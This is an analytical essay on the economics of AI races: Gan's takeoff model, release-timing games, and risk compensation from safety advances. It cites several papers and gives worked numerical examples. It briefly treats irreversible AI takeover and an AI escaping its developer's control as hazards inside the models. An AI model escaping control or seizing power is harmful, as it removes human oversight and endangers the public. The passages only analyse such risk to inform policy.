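The 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies all come from one worked example by the AI Futures Project. The 75 percent is the chance, in that example, of an irreversible AI takeover if companies go at full speed. The group offered these figures "for the sake of example" and said it was "highly uncertain" about how fast a takeoff would be and how hard it would be to make AI safe.

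The same example is used to estimate the benefit of delay. The AI Futures Project guessed that if outside assessors judged each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance of a takeover would fall to around 40 percent. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff would achieve the same reduction, and calculates from this how much a month of safety research must be worth. That is a large assumption, because the assessors in the original proposal could also make companies use safer methods and withdraw models that misbehaved. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only add months of exposure, so V would be negative at every speed and even a common rule would not slow them down.

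A regulator would face the same uncertainty. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) uses the same takeoff model to study limits on monthly hazard. Gan concludes that nobody can guarantee both a ceiling on risk and a maximum delay without knowing the minimum progress that safety research will make.

Gan does not measure the strength of the contest either. Gan assumes that racing labs put 50 percent of their compute into research and chooses κ to match. The result is how strong the contest would have to be to explain that share, given everything else in the model. Discounting and uncounted hazard justify a hurdle of only 0.75 percent, so the contest has to account for the rest. Anything else that makes companies hurry, such as a belief that the danger is exaggerated, would also be counted as business stealing.

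The result is sensitive to how strong the contest is assumed to be. If it were half as strong, the labs would put 8 percent of their compute into research and the chance of disaster would be 49 percent. If it were twice as strong, they would go as fast as the model allows, and the chance of disaster would be 81 percent.

### Where the fit fails

For some inputs, such as a low level of danger, no value of κ makes labs choose the assumed speed of 50 percent. If the chance of disaster at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, discounting and uncounted hazard are enough by themselves to push labs past the assumed speed. At a 10 percent chance, for example, V is only 0.63 percent a month, which is below the hurdle of 0.75 percent even without any contest.

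This matters because many people would put the risk that low. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher's estimate is 5 to 10 percent, although those surveys did not ask specifically about a full-speed takeoff. If the heads of AI companies privately believe something similar, the model can explain their speed even without a prize for being first.

Gan also refits the model with a 25 percent chance of disaster at full speed. The racing hurdle is then 1.7 percent a month, about seven times that under a common rule, which would lower the risk to 3.8 percent. The contest explains 69 percent of the gap if Gan removes it first and 20 percent if Gan removes it second, for an average of 44 percent. So at this level of danger, uncounted hazard is on average the larger cause. Which cause matters more therefore depends on how dangerous AI is, which is what people disagree about most.

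The fit also fails when the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months. The same total danger is then spread over fewer months, so each extra month of exposure is more dangerous. With a 9-month takeoff, V is highest when labs put 16 percent of their compute into research, and falls if they go faster. A lab whose rivals were all at 50 percent would do better by almost stopping or by going as fast as it could, so 50 percent cannot be an equilibrium. If κ keeps its original value, the labs still race as fast as they can, finish in 7 months and face a 77 percent chance of disaster.

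A takeoff that short is well within the range forecasters consider. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project's median forecasts in October 2026 for how long this period would last ran from 9 to 18 months. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the group's forecasts much earlier and gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If the takeoff began in 2027 and ended before 2028, it would last less than a year, which is too short for Gan's fit.

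Their main evidence was the research group METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data behind the estimate. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do in messy real work, and cites internal figures from OpenAI and Google. If Naam is right and the takeoff is slow, Gan's main result holds up well. With a 36-month takeoff, removing the contest first still closes 65 points of the 71-point gap between racing and a common rule.

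The fit also fails if the 12-month pause would leave the chance of disaster above about 49 percent, instead of the assumed 40, or if more than about 79 percent of the hazard comes from having capable models in use rather than from training new ones. In both cases, waiting does less good than Gan's baseline assumes.

### Who is left out

The common rule maximises the labs' expected payoff and leaves out everyone else's interests. Customers would wait 51 months longer for the most capable models, as would patients who might benefit from medicines those models helped to discover, so including them would favour going faster. But a disaster would harm billions of people who own no part of any lab, and including them would favour more caution. Gan says the common rule is not the best outcome for society, so the 69 months is not a recommended delay.

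Some of that delay is also badly timed. In the model, a lab must keep the same research share throughout, even though at full speed three quarters of the hazard comes in the last 3 months. The AI Futures Project criticises limits of this kind because they add most of their delay early, when AI is less capable, and extra time is worth more later. A rule that let labs move quickly at first and slow down near the end might achieve the same safety with less delay.

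Like the models in the previous section, this one has each lab choose only once, so it does not show how one lab's early release might lead the others to release early too.

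## Does one early release make the others release early?

A developer that expects a rival to release a new AI system next month could rush out its own or wait to see how the rival's system turns out. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models when a company would do each. In the model, expecting a rival to release early sometimes makes a company release early too and sometimes gives it a reason to wait.

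### Release now or test first

Two firms each have a finished AI product that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its product in the first of two periods, or spend that period testing it privately and release it in the second if the tests find nothing wrong. The tests never fail a safe product, but they may miss an unsafe one.

A safe product earns a profit in each period it is on sale. If a product is unsafe, it causes a catastrophe as soon as it goes on sale, and its owner pays for part of the damage and withdraws it, which stops further harm. Two firms selling in the same period normally split the market equally. But a firm that released a safe product in the first period has a first-mover advantage, so it keeps more than half of the market if its rival joins in the second.

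AI companies use similar methods, so if one company's product is unsafe, a rival's is more likely to be unsafe too. A rival's release therefore gives a firm evidence about the safety of its own product. Suppose a firm's product has a 60 percent chance of being unsafe, its tests catch three unsafe products in four, and the correlation between the two products' safety is 0.5. If the firm's product passes its tests, the chance that it is unsafe falls to 27 percent. That chance falls from 27 to 10 percent if the rival's product has proved safe, but rises from 27 to 50 percent if the rival's product has caused a catastrophe.

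Choi and colleagues focus on products dangerous enough that a release would lose money on average if there were only one period. With safer products, both firms would release immediately, which would also maximise their joint profit.

### When both firms rush

Suppose a safe product earns 100 per period for a firm that has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs its owner 100. Each product has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe, private tests catch every unsafe product, and an early firm keeps 80 percent of the market. These numbers are invented, but the payoffs follow from the paper's formulas. Suppose also that the products are so alike that both are safe or both are unsafe.

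If both firms wait, there is a 45 percent chance that each can sell a safe product to half the market, so each expects to earn 22.5. If only one releases early, it has a 45 percent chance of earning 100 now and 80 later and a 55 percent chance of losing 100. It expects to earn 26, and its rival expects 9. If both release early, they share the profits and losses, and each expects 17.5.

The table gives one firm's payoffs, first for identical products and then for products whose risks are unrelated.

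| | Identical, rival waits | Identical, rival releases early | Unrelated, rival waits | Unrelated, rival releases early |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Firm releases early** | 26 | 17.5 | 31 | 29.9 |
| **Firm waits** | 22.5 | 9 | 34.9 | 28.8 |

With identical products, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both release early and get 17.5 each, although each would get 22.5 if both waited. The public faces a 55 percent chance of a catastrophe that the tests would have prevented.

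Two firms with unrelated products are in a coordination game, where both waiting is an equilibrium and so is both rushing. Choi and colleagues call the rush, which is the bad outcome, a race driven by fear of missing out. Here one firm's early release, or just the expectation of it, causes the other to release early too.

Similar technologies make the race worse because a head start only benefits a firm if its rival stays in the market. When the products are alike, a firm with a safe product always has a competitor with a safe product, so its head start always matters. When the risks are unrelated, a firm with a safe product will often get the whole market even without a head start, because its rival's product turns out to be unsafe.

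The fear of missing out depends on the questionable assumption that two firms releasing together each bear half of the loss they would bear alone. That makes sense for faulty advice, where the damage depends on the number of customers, but less sense for a model that helps someone build a weapon. If a firm with half the market still bore the full loss of 100, joining an early rival in the unrelated case would be worth only about 2, while waiting would still be worth 28.8. The identical case would then end with one early release instead of two.

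The result changes again if a disaster ruins both firms no matter which one causes it, as in Gan's model. With identical products, a firm that waits while its rival releases faces the same danger but gains less. It would expect to lose 46 by waiting and 10 by releasing too, so it would release.

Some developers may hurry for reasons other than sales. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes "benevolent preemption", in which a developer believes it must be first because its rivals are less careful. The paper cites Amodei's argument that Anthropic has to be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards. If several developers each believe they are the most careful, they all go faster, even though at least some of them are wrong.

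### Letting the rival go first

Changing the numbers slightly produces the opposite problem. Suppose the products are identical and have a 60 percent chance of being unsafe. The tests catch only three in four unsafe products, and an early firm keeps just 55 percent of the market.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Firm releases early** | 2 | 10 |
| **Firm waits** | 6.9 | 18 |

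A firm that waits while its rival releases early learns for certain whether its own product is safe, without risking anything. The product has a 40 percent chance of being safe, in which case the firm gets 45 percent of the market, so its expected payoff is 18. Each firm therefore waits for the other, neither releases early, and each earns 6.9. If both had released early, each would have earned 10, because they would have known in the second period whether to stay on the market, instead of relying on tests that miss a quarter of unsafe products.

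Economists call this free-riding. Choi and colleagues call the result insufficient entry, meaning that fewer firms release early than would maximise joint profit.

In this example, releasing early is better for society only if the damage from a catastrophe is less than about 1.2 times what a safe product is worth to firms and customers in one period. Otherwise, the firms' reluctance to release early helps the public. Choi and colleagues also find, more generally, that when the potential damage is large and the two periods count about equally, society is best off if neither firm releases early.

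Free-riding also requires the other firm to survive the first firm's release. The model assumes that a dangerous product can do harm for one period and then be withdrawn. That is reasonable for a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice or a coding agent that deletes files, but not for an AI that escapes its developer's control, because the harm might also put the firm that waited out of business.

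### What changes as the danger grows

As products become more likely to be unsafe, the main problem changes from too many early releases to too few, and eventually neither occurs. Choi and colleagues draw the boundaries between these regimes for the case where liability equals one period's profit. The table gives the chance that a product is unsafe in each regime.

| Market share an early firm keeps | Race to the bottom | Too little early release | No distortion |
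| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 50–55% | 55–73% | Above 73% |
| 80% | 50–62% | 62–73% | Above 73% |

When the danger is in the lowest range, the expected loss from an early release is small, and a head start can make up for it. At higher levels of danger, the loss is large enough that each firm would rather the other bore it. Above 73 percent, the firms would not release early even if they coordinated. The problem named in each column arises only for some combinations of testing quality and similarity, so a product in the first column doesn't always cause a race.

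The boundaries also assume that firms wait whenever waiting and rushing are both equilibria. Without that assumption, fear of missing out can also cause a race in the middle range. The 50 percent starting point results from the assumed liability. If an unsafe product cost its owner nine times the profit from a safe one, the analysis would start at 10 percent.

Better private tests make waiting more valuable, but firms may still release without running them. In the race example above, both firms skipped testing even though the tests were perfect.

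### How much earlier does the first release come?

With only two periods, a release is either early or late. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a preliminary paper, lets two firms choose any date. In an example based on Qi's formulas, a product's quality after t years of development is 1 − e^(−t), so it improves quickly at first and then more slowly. Money loses value at a rate of 0.1 a year. The first firm to release gets 60 percent of the market and the second gets 40 percent. A firm's payoff is therefore

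e^(−0.1t) × (1 − e^(−t)) × its market share.

A firm with no rivals keeps developing until quality is improving by only 10 percent a year. This happens when e^t = 11, or after about 2.4 years. Quality is then 0.91, and the whole market is worth 0.72.

If both firms waited until then, each would get 0.36. But a firm that released a day earlier would get 60 percent of the market, worth 0.43. Its rival could anticipate this and release a day before that, and so on.

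The undercutting stops when leading is worth no more than following. A firm whose rival has already released has no reason to hurry, so it takes the full 2.4 years and gets 40 percent of 0.72, or 0.29.

| Date of first release | Quality | Payoff from leading | Payoff from following at 2.4 years | Payoff if both release on this date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.4 years | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
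| 1.5 years | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 1 year | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 0.72 years | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 years | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.19 |

So the threat of being beaten brings the first release forward from 2.4 years to about 0.72, and quality falls from 0.91 to 0.51.

Qi states that both firms release at that date, but this doesn't fit the payoffs. Releasing together is worth 0.24 to each firm, but either could get 0.29 by releasing after the other. The reading that fits the payoffs is that one firm releases first and the other waits. Qi reaches that conclusion for firms that develop at different speeds, where the faster one releases first and the slower one releases later.

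The correction matters for safety. Qi measures the harm from a release as (1 − quality)², which is 0.24 for the early product and less than 0.01 for the late one. The total harm would be 0.48 if both releases were early, and about 0.25 if one were early and the other late.

In this model, a firm hurries because it fears a rival will release first, so the pressure ends once the rival has released. The pressure eases less for real developers, because they are soon competing over the next model.

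Qi treats simultaneous release as a prediction and cites November 2025, when xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released new models within two weeks of each other. But the same formulas give a gap of about 1.7 years between releases when one firm leads and the other waits, which is much longer than the gaps seen in the industry. Clusters of releases need another explanation, such as developers getting new chips at around the same time, or finishing a model and then timing its launch to match a rival's.

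### If a better model is a more dangerous one

Qi assumes that harm falls as quality rises, and that a perfect product does no harm. This is reasonable for errors, since a model that has had more training and testing should make fewer of them. It is a bad assumption for misuse, because a model that is better at biology or at finding security flaws is more useful to people who want to do damage.

Suppose harm were instead the square of quality. The same race would then reduce the harm from the first release from 0.83, for a product that took 2.4 years, to 0.26, for one that took 0.72. The firms would behave the same way, because harm to others doesn't affect their payoffs, but the public would now benefit from the earlier release, at least until the stronger product arrived.

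That is probably too optimistic, because a single number for quality combines what a model can do with how well its developer has tested and secured it. Training longer makes a model more capable, but work on safeguards after training adds little or no capability, and a developer is most likely to cut that work short when a rival is about to launch. If competition brings forward the release of a model that is already trained, the public gets the same capability with less protection.

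When a model's capabilities are themselves dangerous, it also matters who gets the model first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) studies a developer whose model can find software flaws for both attackers and defenders. An attacker has to find a flaw and write code that exploits it, while a defender has to find the same flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it.

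If each step takes a week and both sides get the model on the same day, the attacker is ready after two weeks and the patch ships after four. If defenders get the model three weeks before the public release, and the attacker cannot find the flaw without it, the patch ships one week after the release, a week before the attacker is ready. Defenders would not have gained this lead if the model had been withheld from everyone or released to everyone later.

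Landolt and colleagues report that Mozilla used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the model's public release. In their calibrated model, the developer does best by releasing early to defenders, but the estimates of what attackers and defenders can do with AI come from a panel of language models, not from observed attacks.

Competition threatens limited early releases, because a developer that gives defenders a month's head start also waits a month for most of its revenue. Qi finds that these releases get shorter as the first-mover advantage grows.

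### How large is the reward for being first?

All of these results depend on how much of the market a developer keeps by releasing first. Choi and colleagues give several reasons to think this share is large. Early users supply data that improves the product, customers who have built their work around one AI system find it hard to switch, and a developer with a better model can use it to build the next one faster. The rising cost of frontier models also means the market can support fewer companies.

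Much of this comes from a 2024 working paper by Korinek and Vipra, who are more cautious. They write that user data "is not the main source of quality gains", and that it is not yet clear whether today's leaders can keep their advantage. Gans (a different economist from Gan) argues in *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that lasting market power will depend on whether companies can trade data with one another. Choi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the benefit of user data may be weak where rivals can get similar data or where learning soon levels off.

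Using a model to build the next one is perhaps the strongest mechanism, but it gives a developer a reason to train a model early, not to release it early. The developer can use the model internally for months while testing it. Releasing it might even help rivals, who can then study it.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of 237 users of AI chat assistants, found that ChatGPT was the most widely used, which is consistent with an advantage from being released first. But 82.4 percent had used at least two assistants in the past six months, and 18 of the 21 people who had switched to Google's Gemini had come from ChatGPT. The respondents were unusually interested in technology, so other people may switch less.

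Businesses seem to switch models less. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that most firms concentrate their use on a single model, though the leading models and developers change often. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* notes that older models on OpenRouter often keep their users, even though the service makes switching very easy. Customers may be avoiding the time and expense of testing a replacement, or they may prefer the old model for their work. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) also found old versions of open-weight models in use beside newer ones, but warns that data from a single point in time can't prove inertia.

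None of these studies measures how much a month's lead is worth in a market where customers already have several good models. A developer needs to know that when deciding whether to spend another month on tests. Even strong evidence of inertia would not answer the question, because ChatGPT got its lead by being the first product of its kind that most people tried.

In Qi's example, the timing of the first release depends heavily on how much of the market the first firm to release gets. With a 55 percent share, the first release comes after 1.05 years. With 60 percent, it comes after 0.72 years, and with 70 percent, Qi's baseline, it comes after 0.38 years, at a quality of only 0.32. Because developers act on what they expect to gain, one that wrongly expected a 70 percent share would release just as early as if it were right.

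## Can cheaper safety leave everyone no safer?

Developers consider the danger as well as the reward when deciding how early to release a model, and safety research can reduce the danger. Suppose researchers find a way to halve the chance that an AI model of any given strength causes a disaster, and every developer adopts it. If developers keep building the same models, the public's risk falls by about half. But they may instead build stronger models that they would previously have thought too dangerous, and the risk could then fall by much less, or not at all.

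A discovery like this is a safety cost cut, and building the stronger models is risk compensation. The usual example comes from the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that drivers largely offset the benefit of safer cars by driving more dangerously. According to *Notes on risk compensation* (Trammell, 2024), later studies of NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, seem to show a large effect, while many studies in other areas found little or none. Trammell points out that the effect can't be zero in general, since people would drive more carefully if their steering wheels had metal spikes pointing at them.

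### Turning safety into capability

Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, ask how AI systems could be just as risky as before several years after a breakthrough that let everyone align many of them cheaply. In their model, a developer can build a range of systems, but the more capable ones are less safe, so it must choose how much safety to give up for performance. A more capable system earns more if it causes no disaster, and it is more likely to beat a rival's.

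A safety breakthrough makes a system of any given performance safer. It also gives the developer a reason to build something more capable, because doing so now sacrifices less safety. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built an interactive version of the model with Trager, explains that in a competitive industry the second effect can completely cancel the first.

A developer can turn safety advances into performance only up to its performance boundary, the highest capability it can reach at a given time however much risk it accepts. Once it is at that boundary, any further safety advance goes entirely into lowering risk. In one of Modeling Cooperation's examples, small improvements in safety methods don't raise total safety at first, because developers convert them all into performance. Total safety starts to rise only once the developers reach the boundary.

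A small safety advance may therefore help most when developers care least about safety. Reckless developers are already at the boundary, whereas careful ones are holding something back and can respond to the advance by holding back less. The boundary may also move if a safety method encourages researchers to invent more powerful systems. Some risk compensation will then occur even among developers at the boundary, though probably less than among those far from it.

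The model can also produce a net increase in risk, but only under the restrictive assumptions that the safety method works at every level of performance and that a particular formula determines who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers this outcome highly unlikely in practice.

### A developer that always takes a 20 percent risk

An invented example, much simpler than the model of Trager and colleagues, shows how a safety advance can disappear. A firm chooses a capability, x. Its chance of causing a disaster is kx, where k is the risk per unit of capability, and a disaster leaves it with nothing. If there is no disaster, its model is worth x^0.25, so doubling capability raises the value by about 19 percent. The firm's expected payoff is therefore

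(1 − kx) × x^0.25.

Raising capability by 1 percent makes success worth about 0.25 percent more but reduces its probability by about kx/(1 − kx) percent. The firm stops raising capability when these two percentages are equal, at kx = 0.2, so it takes a 20 percent risk whatever the value of k. If a safety advance halves k from 0.1 to 0.05, the firm doubles its capability from 2 to 4, and the risk stays the same.

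The table adds a performance boundary at a capability of 5.

| Risk per unit of capability (k) | Capability with no boundary | Risk with no boundary | Capability with a boundary of 5 | Risk with a boundary of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 2 | 20% | 2 | 20% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 20% | 4 | 20% |
| 0.04 | 5 | 20% | 5 | 20% |
| 0.02 | 10 | 20% | 5 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 20 | 20% | 5 | 5% |

The 20 percent comes from the exponent. If success were worth x^0.5, the firm would take a 33 percent risk. The assumption that risk rises in a straight line doesn't matter much. If the risk were kx², with the original exponent, the firm would take an 11 percent risk whatever the value of k, and halving k would raise its capability by about 41 percent.

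The result depends mostly on two other assumptions. One is that a given percentage increase in capability raises the value of success by the same percentage, however capable the model already is. The other is that the safety advance cuts risk in the same proportion for weak and strong models. If the advance instead halved the risk of models up to a capability of 2 and did nothing for stronger ones, the firm would stay at 2, because anything stronger would be as dangerous as before. Its risk would then fall from 20 to 10 percent.

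Trammell draws the same lesson from a similar model. Safety research that works at every level of capability lets a developer give up less chance of survival for each gain in capability. Trammell compares this to a fall in the price of carrots. A shopper who always spends the same amount on carrots will buy more of them when they get cheaper, and just as many potatoes as before. A developer who behaves the same way will choose more capability and leave the chance of survival unchanged. Trammell suggests that, other things being equal, safety researchers should look for ways to protect the systems developers are about to release anyway, without making it much safer to release the ones they are holding back.

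The firm in the example also knows exactly how well the new method works. If it believed that k had fallen from 0.1 to 0.05 when k had fallen only to 0.08, it would build a model with a capability of 4 and take a 32 percent risk without realising it. The safety advance would then have made things worse because the firm overrated it.

### When only one developer has the better method

Now give the firm a rival. A disaster at either one ruins both, and each firm's chance of winning the market equals its share of their combined capability. The prize is again worth the winner's own capability to the power 0.25. For firm A, the expected payoff is

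(1 − k₁x₁) × (1 − k₂x₂) × x₁/(x₁ + x₂) × x₁^0.25.

With k = 0.1 for both firms, each builds a model with a capability of about 4.3 and takes a 42.9 percent risk of causing a disaster, compared with 20 percent when it had no rival. The chance that at least one of them causes a disaster is 67.3 percent. Both the formula and these figures are invented. If both firms halve k, each doubles its capability and all the risks stay the same.

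The result is less obvious if firm A alone finds a way to halve k. The table separates the direct effect of the discovery from the firms' responses.

| | A's own risk | B's own risk | Chance of a disaster | B's chance of the prize |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the discovery | 42.9% | 42.9% | 67.3% | 50% |
| A uses the method; neither changes its capability | 21.4% | 42.9% | 55.1% | 50% |
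| A raises its capability; B does not respond | 37.9% | 42.9% | 64.5% | 36% |
| Both have adjusted fully | 38.5% | 46.6% | 67.2% | 38% |

If neither firm responded, A's discovery would lower the chance of a disaster by 12 percentage points. But A builds a much stronger model, which cancels most of that reduction, and B's response cancels nearly all the rest. B takes more risk because it has fallen behind. A firm with a small share of the combined capability gains proportionally more from a little extra capability, and it has less to lose in a disaster.

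So A's discovery barely benefits the public. Even if A cut its k to a tenth, the chance of a disaster would fall only to 66 percent. This result doesn't depend much on the exponent. If the prize were worth the same however capable the winner's model was, halving A's k would lower the chance of a disaster only from 55.6 to 55.3 percent.

Although A has only made its own technology safer, B's expected payoff falls by about 23 percent, while A's rises by about 45 percent. If A shared the method, both firms' payoffs would be about 19 percent higher than before the discovery. A therefore has a commercial reason to keep the method secret, and in this example the public wouldn't be safer if A published it. That last result depends heavily on the firms being able to build stronger models. With both firms limited to their original capability of 4.3, the chance of a disaster would be 55 percent if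 A kept the method secret and 38 percent if A shared it.

### Technologies that are too dangerous to use

Making a technology safer can change a developer's behaviour most when the developer has been avoiding it altogether. Trammell gives the example of aeroplanes. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly and almost nobody would die in a crash. Early safety improvements therefore led to more deaths, because they persuaded people to fly. Later improvements made each flight much safer, and passengers had little to gain from taking more risks in return, since flying recklessly might save them only a few minutes.

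Trammell's model has the same pattern. A lab chooses capability, C, after others have done an amount of safety research, S. The chance that no catastrophe occurs is e^(−C/S), and the lab's payoff if none occurs is C + v. Here v is the value of life without AI, on a scale where a catastrophe has value 0. The lab's best choice is C = S − v, or 0 if that is negative. The table gives the resulting chance of a catastrophe.

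| Safety research (S) | v = 1, no limit on capability | v = 1, capability at most 3 | v = 0, no limit | v = −1, no limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 63% | 86% |
| 2 | 39% | 39% | 63% | 78% |
| 4 | 53% | 53% | 63% | 71% |
| 8 | 58% | 31% | 63% | 68% |
| 30 | 62% | 10% | 63% | 64% |

When v is 1, the lab's leaders prefer life without AI to a catastrophe. They deploy nothing until enough safety research exists, and after that, more research makes a catastrophe more likely. When v is 0, they think life without AI is as bad as a catastrophe, and safety research doesn't change the risk. Without a limit on capability, research lowers the risk only when v is negative, meaning they think life without AI is worse than a catastrophe. Trammell considers positive values more typical, but expects real systems to eventually reach a limit, as in the column where the risk rises and then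 falls.

A higher risk can be worth taking. The lab chooses it because the benefits have grown too, just as a passenger accepts a small risk of a crash in order to travel. The lab's choice harms anyone who bears the risk without getting much of the benefit.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, finds a similar effect in a race between two states for a military technology. In each period, a state can use the most capable version it knows how to build, use a weaker but safer version, or wait. A state that waits may eventually learn to use the technology without danger. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e, the enmity between the states, which is always less than 1.

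In one of the paper's examples, enmity is low, at 0.3, and one state starts ahead. The third column of the table follows from the paper's equations and the settings for this example.

| Risk each time a state uses its most capable version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above about 20% | Both wait; if they draw level, they use the safer version | About 4% |
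| About 17 to 20% | The leader uses the safer version and the laggard waits; if they draw level, both use their most capable version | 9 to 10% |
| Just below 17% | Both use their most capable version from the start | About 18% |
| 5%, the lowest possible in this example | Both use their most capable version from the start | About 5% |

A safety advance that lowered the risk of using the technology from 21 to 16 percent would make a disaster more than four times as likely, because states that had been waiting would start using it. Even if the advance lowered the risk to 5 percent, a disaster would still be more likely than before. These results are for the safest equilibrium available to the states, so the increase isn't due to a failure to coordinate.

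Higher enmity makes the race more dangerous, but it also makes safety research more likely to help, because the states are already more willing to use the dangerous version. Like the developers at the performance boundary, they then have no restraint left to give up. Stafford and colleagues find that safety advances can still backfire when a disaster harms only the state that causes it.

The paper also helps explain firm B's behaviour. It shows that a close race can be safer than one in which a state is behind but still has a decent chance of winning by cutting corners. If enmity is high, that state will gamble on its less advanced technology, and it may become more cautious once it catches up. If it is too far behind to win even by gambling, it usually waits. This differs from Armstrong and colleagues' result that a narrow lead is the most dangerous, partly because a state in this paper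 can wait for a safe version rather than having to compete immediately.

Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes delay sharing safety findings until they are good enough to make a large difference, or work on a weaker version that states could use instead. This advice makes sense for a weapon nobody has deployed, but it seems much riskier for AI models that hundreds of millions of people already use, because withholding a safety method would leave those people exposed while the developers carried on.

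### How much of the gain do racing labs give back?

Risk compensation is much weaker in Gan's takeoff model. Gan varies the safety yield, the amount of safety knowledge that a month of safety research produces, and keeps everything else the same, including the prize. The table compares the chance of disaster if the three labs kept their original speed with the chance after they adjust it. These are again results for a scenario, not estimates.

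| Safety yield | Chance of disaster at the original speed | Compute for capability research after adjusting | Chance of disaster after adjusting | Part of the gain given back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% | – |
| 1.25 times baseline | 63% | 61% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 times baseline | 51% | 78% | 59% | 34% |
| 2 times baseline | 32% | 95% | 44% | 29% |

The labs speed up, which cancels 26 to 34 percent of the gain, but the public keeps the rest. The cancelled part is smaller in the last row than in the one above it, probably because the labs have reached a limit. Every chip that isn't reserved for safety is already going into research.

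The labs respond so little partly because a higher yield makes each month of safety research remove a larger share of the remaining hazard, but also leaves less hazard to remove. At racing speed these two effects nearly cancel, so a 10 percent higher yield lowers the value of a month's delay by only 2 percent.

A better safety yield can even slow the labs down. At three quarters of the baseline yield, the labs put 95 percent of their compute into research and face an 89 percent chance of disaster, because another month of delay never removes enough hazard to make waiting worthwhile for a racing lab. Raising the yield to the baseline makes waiting worthwhile, and the labs cut research to 50 percent of their compute. The risk then falls by 14 percentage points, compared with 11 if research had been at 50 percent throughout.

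Fudenberg and Koh also find that faster safety progress favours pacing over racing, but racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as firms can develop.

Gan gets a similar result by requiring labs to do more safety research rather than making that research more productive. If every lab had to raise the share of its compute used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, each would learn roughly 1.6 times as fast. The labs would respond by putting all their remaining compute into capability research, and the chance of disaster would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety share would lower that chance to about 4 percent.

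The labs cannot choose their own safety share in these calculations, which therefore leave out another way the gain could be lost. A developer that benefits from somebody else's safety research may do less of its own. Trammell calls this crowding out, to distinguish it from risk compensation. An outside observer would see crowding out as a smaller safety budget and risk compensation as a stronger model.

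### Cheaper computing

Safety and capability research both need chips, so cheaper computing makes both cheaper, and the net effect on safety isn't obvious. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) presents a model in which developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety.

The answer depends on three numbers. Safety rises with safety compute to the power α, and performance rises with performance compute to the power β. A given amount of safety compute also achieves less when the system is more capable. That effect is θ, so a system with 1 percent more performance is about θ percent less safe unless the developer spends more on safety. Here "safety" means the odds against causing a disaster, such as 9 to 1. If a developer doubles both kinds of compute, its safety is multiplied by

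2^(α − θβ).

Safety rises if θ is less than α/β and falls if θ is greater. Jensen and colleagues find that when the developers are identical, cheaper computing makes the industry safer under the same condition, θ < α/β.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1, and a developer starts with a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. If θ is 0.5, doubling both safety compute and performance compute lowers the chance to about 8.5 percent. If θ is 1.5, the same doubling raises it to about 11.7 percent, and the developer would have to multiply its safety compute by 2.8 each time it doubled its performance compute to stay as safe as before. Nobody has a good estimate of θ for frontier models. θ could be negative for products like self-driving cars, which customers won't buy unless they are safe.

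The effect of a discount for only one developer depends on its size. A very large discount lets that developer win easily while maintaining a high level of safety, so the risk falls towards zero. This would not hold if the developer valued more performance for its own sake. A modest discount can increase the risk, since it gives one developer a small lead and the others may cut safety to catch up. Jensen and colleagues based these findings on numerical solutions for many combinations of settings, and describe them as robust observations, not strict mathematical results.

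Giving the discount to the more careful developer can also backfire. Jensen and colleagues find that when developers differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, helping the less worried one is often better. This is because a less worried developer cuts its safety spending more sharply when it falls behind than a careful one does. Jensen's summary of the work, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, suggests that a discount for developers that pass a safety audit would probably be better than simply changing prices.

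### Are developers holding anything back?

All the predictions of strong risk compensation depend on developers holding back for safety reasons. One reader of Trammell's post objected that AI companies were not holding back and might never do so. If they always build the most capable systems they can, they cannot respond to a safety advance by building more capable ones, so nothing offsets it. Trammell agreed that there was little restraint in 2024, but thought this could change once AI offered huge benefits along with serious dangers.

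There are now some signs of that change, such as Anthropic's decision to give defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview. A better safeguard against misuse might have let the company release the model to everyone sooner. The public would then have had a useful model earlier, but defenders would have had less of a head start. But delaying a release is far from the complete restraint in the aeroplane example.

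Developers usually need months to build a stronger model in response to a safety advance, and the public is safer in the meantime. Trammell expects risk compensation to be only partial in most cases, partly for this reason. The lag also makes the effect hard to measure, because a model released a year later might be partly a response to a safety paper that people have since forgotten.

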